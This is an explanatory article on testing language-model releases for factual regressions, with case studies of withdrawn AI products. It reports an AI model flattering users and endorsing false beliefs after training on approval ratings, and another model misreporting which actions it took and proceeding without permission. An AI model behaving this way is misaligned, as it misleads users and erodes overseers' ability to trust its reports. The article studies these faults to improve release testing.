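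For ongoing monitoring, hamel.dev recommends investigating when the lower confidence limit crosses a threshold. This makes sense when the current version has a good record and the question is whether something has changed. A new version has no such record, so the upper limit is a better guide to whether to release it to more people.

### What a regression justifies, and finding its cause

An offline regression can justify blocking a release even if nobody knows how many users it would affect, since the current version remains available and waiting usually does little harm. It can't by itself justify withdrawing a live version, because the test may over-represent questions that users seldom ask. A regression measured on live traffic against a randomised control group can justify a rollback, even if the cause is unknown. A rise in the error rate after full release is weaker evidence, because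 no control group remains. It justifies investigating before rolling back, unless the errors are so dangerous that waiting would be unreasonable.

Neither kind of regression shows what went wrong. A release may combine a new model with a new system prompt and a changed search tool, and a randomised test measures their combined effect. *CARE* (2026), a paper about a customer-service system, separates detection from diagnosis. The system inspects live conversations continuously, but because traffic changes, its developers treat the rate of confirmed failures only as a warning sign and compare versions on a fixed set of cases. The live rate is also a lower bound, because unreviewed conversations count towards the total but not as failures. Reviewing more conversations could therefore raise the rate even if the model stayed the same.

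To diagnose a confirmed failure, the developers replay the conversation and, where possible, change the model, the instructions and the tools one at a time. For example, suppose a release with a new model and a new system prompt raises the error rate from 5% to 7%, and the developer replays the same conversations with all four combinations:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5.0% | 6.6% |
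| New model | 5.2% | 7.0% |

These invented results would suggest that the prompt was the main cause. Restoring the old prompt would remove 1.8 of the 2.0 extra points, so the developer could keep the new model. If the replay took days, rolling back the whole release first would still be sensible.

*CARE* also checks whether a tool, the servers or the grader caused the apparent failure, and uses only failures traced to the model as training data. Training on other failures could teach the model to work around a broken tool or satisfy a faulty grader. When a replay can't isolate one cause, *CARE* records several causes or marks the cause as unknown.

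## Cases in which a release was withdrawn or restricted

Companies have withdrawn or restricted language-model products several times since 2022 because of factual errors or closely related faults. OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 is the best documented case, because the company described the tests it had run and the warnings it had overruled.

### How GPT-4o learned to agree with its users

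OpenAI builds such updates from many small training changes, which it tests separately and then combines. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI, the April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

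An example with invented numbers shows how this can lead a model to endorse false beliefs. Suppose a user says that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks for help with an essay about it. The model can correct the user or play along. If user approval has weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, an answer's reward is

(1 − *w*) × main score + *w* × approval score

| Answer | Main score | Approval score | Reward at *w* = 0.3 | Reward at *w* = 0.5 |
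|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the user | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Plays along | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

Playing along scores higher than the correction once *w* exceeds 0.4. If *w* started at 0.2 and three changes each raised it by 0.1, the correction would still score higher after any one change, but not after all three. This fits OpenAI's account, in which each change looked beneficial by itself but the combination may have shifted the model toward playing along.

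*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that a sycophantic model sides with the user even when the user is objectively wrong. The model can do this without losing any knowledge. It could still answer correctly if asked neutrally whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, so its score on a set like SimpleQA needn't fall. In a more serious example, from an experiment described in The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, ChatGPT applauded an acute psychotic episode.

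### Why the tests looked favourable

None of OpenAI's release evaluations measured sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but hadn't made this work part of the release process. Its expert testers were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style than about sycophancy.

The A/B test measured whether users liked the answers, and the new reward signal had trained the model to give answers users liked. A good result was therefore likely whether or not the model had become less truthful. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, says the update relied too much on short-term feedback, which suggests that the test also focused too much on immediate reactions. Someone may enjoy one flattering answer but be tired of them after a week. OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction,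 which should help with the flattery but still doesn't measure truth.

A direct test for sycophancy is not hard to build. The developer asks questions with known answers, first neutrally and then with the user suggesting a wrong answer, and counts how often the model changes its answer. OpenAI itself measured sycophancy, offline and on live users, when it released GPT-5 a few months later. xAI's test of Grok 4.1 was similar to the paired-question test above.

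OpenAI launched the update because its figures were good, although a few testers felt that something was slightly off. It later called this the wrong decision. It is less clear that the company should have known better at the time. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year, and it doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about versions that turned out fine. If they doubted most updates, their doubts about this one were weak evidence.

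### How the fault came to light

OpenAI didn't announce the ChatGPT update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Users complained, and OpenAI was also monitoring its own usage data. On the Sunday, two days after the rollout reached everyone, chief executive Sam Altman called recent updates "too sycophant-y and annoying", as CTV News' *ChatGPT update pulled for overly supportive behaviour* reports. The rollback began four days after the rollout started and took about a day. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

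OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to block a launch if rough measurements or testers' judgement suggest a problem, even when A/B test results look good. It said it would announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

The new rule will catch more bad updates but also stop some good ones. The number of good updates it stops depends on how often testers dislike a harmless change. OpenAI could measure this by recording testers' verdicts before each launch and comparing them with what happened afterwards.

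### Galactica: a poor test result before release

In November 2022, Meta opened a public demo of Galactica, a language model trained on material that included 48 million scientific papers. Its developers had tested its truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on health, law, finance and other subjects. *Galactica* (2022), the research paper, reports that the largest version chose the right answer 26% of the time, compared with 21% for OPT and 19% for BLOOM, two other large models. The paper acknowledges that performance was "still low". It also warns that the model's citations favoured popular papers and that the model probably needed additions before anyone used it in a product.

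Meta nevertheless promoted Galactica's ability to summarise academic literature and write encyclopedia articles. Scientists trying the demo soon found that it invented research papers and credited them to real authors, according to Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible*. Meta took the demo down on 17 November, after three days, but kept the models available to researchers, according to Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch*.

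TruthfulQA doesn't test for invented citations, but the model's score of 26% was already a reason for caution. Testers could have found the invented citations simply by asking the model for references and looking them up.

Meta's head of AI research, Joelle Pineau, gave a different explanation a year later in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), saying that Galactica hallucinated less than other models and that the problem was the gap between a research project and what people expected of it. The comparison with ChatGPT partly supports her explanation. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after Galactica with the same weakness, openly acknowledged it, and kept the product online, so the error rate alone can't explain why only Galactica was withdrawn. A model that people expect to write scientific papers has to meet a higher standard than one presented as a chatbot that makes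 mistakes.

Pineau said that Meta had since learned to publish a guide to responsible use with its models. Meta made researchers apply for access to Llama, its next major model, but someone leaked it within about a week.

### AI Overviews: questions nobody had asked before

In May 2024, Google launched AI Overviews in the United States, showing users generated answers above its search results. Google's *AI Overviews* lists three ways the company had looked for errors before launch: stress tests by people trying to provoke bad answers, evaluations on samples of typical queries, and tests on a share of real search traffic. It also says accuracy was about the same as for featured snippets, the web page extracts Google had long displayed above other results, but gives no figure for either.

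Within days, users were sharing absurd answers on social media. One recommended using glue to keep cheese on a pizza, advice that PPC Land traces to an old forum post. Another response, to "How many rocks should I eat?", used material from a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website.

Google said that practically nobody had asked the question about rocks before the screenshots spread. A random sample of earlier queries, however large, would therefore almost certainly have missed it. The launch also changed what people searched for, because some users began typing nonsense to provoke mistakes. The typical queries couldn't represent these searches, even if they gave a fair picture of ordinary ones.

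Checking answers against their sources wouldn't have caught the false answer about rocks either, because the answer matched its source. Google designed AI Overviews to show only information supported by top web results, and Google says this answer faithfully linked to one of the few pages on the subject. The stress test could have caught the error if someone had thought to ask absurd questions and had checked whether the answers were true.

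By 30 May, about two weeks after launching AI Overviews, Google had made more than a dozen changes to the feature. It improved the detection of nonsensical queries, limited the use of satire and forum posts, and stopped showing AI Overviews for some kinds of questions where they had been unhelpful. It also tightened the rules for health queries.

Google reported that fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview had produced a violation of its content policies. This figure doesn't measure factual errors, because the policies concern harmful, obscene or otherwise prohibited content, and an answer can be wrong without breaking them. It also counts each unique query once, no matter how many people typed it.

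Public complaints contain errors too. Google says that many of the viral screenshots were fake, including ones about smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars. A company should first check its own records for the answer shown in a screenshot, to avoid wasting time on faults that don't exist.

### Apple: false headlines under other companies' logos

Apple's feature condensed several phone notifications into a short summary. Before releasing it, Apple (2024) had people grade 750 responses for each kind of summary, on inputs chosen to represent real use. A summary counted as poor if it did badly on any of five criteria. Apple reported that its models produced better summaries than a comparable model, but that summaries occasionally lost important nuance.

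In December 2024, the BBC complained about an alert, displayed with its logo, that falsely said Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering a health insurance executive, had shot himself. A New York Times story about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu was summarized as "Netanyahu arrested" (Willison, 2024). Another alert announced that Luke Littler had won the world darts final before the match was played, according to Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025).

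Apple didn't reply to the BBC until January, when it promised to make clearer that AI had written the summaries. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* (2025) reports that this drew more criticism, because labels wouldn't correct false headlines. In mid-January, about a month after the complaint, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. It kept them for other apps but put them in italics.

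Two features of Apple's test could explain how it missed the problem, or failed to act on it. Beating another model is a relative standard, which a model can meet while still making serious mistakes. And 750 responses are too few to detect rare ones reliably. If one summary in a thousand reported something false, a sample of 750 would contain no such summary 47% of the time. (Apple's overview doesn't break the results down by type of app, so the number of news alerts in the sample may have been much smaller.)

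Yet this fault would have been the easiest to find offline. News alerts are public, so Apple could have collected thousands without using private data, and a grader needs only the original alerts to check a summary. Live monitoring would have been harder. Willison understood that the summaries were generated on the phones. If so, Apple presumably couldn't inspect a sample as a chatbot company can. It would have had to rely on complaints, which the BBC had a strong reason to make because its name was on the false headline.

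Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, said Apple shouldn't bring the feature back until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines. No test could establish that, because a sample without errors only puts an upper limit on the error rate.

### Restrictions in 2026

After a Guardian investigation, Google removed AI Overviews in January 2026 for two questions about the normal range of liver test results. According to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026), the answers gave ranges without explaining that they depend on factors such as age, sex and ethnicity. The ranges may have been right for some people and misleading for others, so a grader that only checked whether a source supported them could have passed the answers.

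The restriction was narrow. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) identifies the two exact phrases affected, and IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that slightly reworded questions could still bring up an AI Overview. Google had said in 2024 that it didn't simply fix queries one by one. It may have been working on a broader repair this time too, but it doesn't comment on individual removals. Health summaries remained common. In August, McPhee's *Charity websites hit by rollout of Google AI answers* (2026) described them as extensive enough to take traffic from charities' websites.

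People routinely search for liver test ranges, so Google could have predicted these questions. Before launch, doctors could have graded the answers to the most common medical searches.

CX Foundation (2026) reports that Who Gives A Crap, a toilet paper retailer, took its AI support agent offline after it misinformed a customer. The company looked for the cause and fixed it, but was still deciding how much to use AI for customer support. A business that uses another company's model can thus withdraw its own product without waiting for the model's developer.

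In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra before any customers had the model. Drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, Pearl (2026) writes in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model had become worse in two respects. It wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

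A model that says it has done something it hasn't is making a false claim, which the developer can check fairly easily against a log of the model's actions. Astra had also become less prone to laziness, so OpenAI gave up an improvement to avoid a regression. It had promised to do this after the GPT-4o rollback, when it listed deception among the faults that could block a launch.

### Which signals exposed the faults

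| Case | What exposed the fault | When the company acted | What it withdrew | Could an offline test have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica, 2022 | Scientists' public criticism | Three days after launch | The public demo | Yes, by looking up its references; TruthfulQA had already given a warning |
| AI Overviews, 2024 | Users' posts, then the press | Within about two weeks of launch | Answers to some kinds of query | Only if it included absurd questions |
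| Apple's news summaries, 2025 | The BBC's complaint and press reports | About a month after the complaint | Summaries for news and entertainment apps | Yes, with past news alerts |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | User complaints and internal monitoring | Four days after the rollout began | The whole update | Yes, with a sycophancy test |
| AI Overviews on liver tests, 2026 | A newspaper investigation | After the newspaper presented its findings | Answers to two exact queries | Yes, with doctors as graders |
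| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Internal checks | Before release | The whole release | OpenAI found it before release |

The last column benefits from hindsight, because designing a test for a known fault is easier than choosing among thousands of possible tests before release. This objection applies most to the question about rocks and least to Apple's case, because summarising notifications accurately was the whole purpose of Apple's feature.

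Outsiders helped to expose five of the six faults. Complaints also drew attention to the server faults at Anthropic that its evaluations had missed. Published cases can't show how often companies find their own mistakes, because outsiders usually never hear about a faulty candidate that a company quietly fixes or blocks.

Let *q* be the share of faults that companies find first, *a* the probability that such a fault becomes public, and *b* the probability that a fault found first by outsiders does. Among published cases, the share that outsiders found first is

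(1 − *q*)*b* ÷ [(1 − *q*)*b* + *qa*]

The published cases are equally consistent with companies finding most faults first and with companies finding few of them first. Suppose companies find 90% of faults first, but only 2% of those become public, compared with 80% of the faults that outsiders find first. Outsiders would then have found the fault first in 82% of published cases, about the same proportion as in the table. If both kinds of fault were equally likely to become public, the same 82% would mean that companies found only 18% of faults first.

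Some kinds of error also get more publicity than others. People are more likely to share a screenshot of advice to eat rocks than one of a slightly wrong date. A false headline under the BBC's logo clearly harms the BBC, which has lawyers and a large audience. Like user-flagged conversations, these cases therefore probably over-represent errors that are easy to recognise, which users are also least likely to believe.

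Most of the explanations come from the companies themselves, and some are convenient for them. Google attributed its errors mainly to unusual queries, and Meta attributed Galactica's failure to other people's expectations. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o is more credible because it discloses the testers' misgivings, an embarrassing detail that outsiders would have struggled to discover. But OpenAI presented its explanation of the cause as an early assessment, and it published no results from retraining the model without the new reward signal.

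Companies could correct much of the reporting bias without revealing details of unreleased models. They would need to publish how many candidates they blocked for factual errors, how many faults they found after release, and who noticed each fault first.
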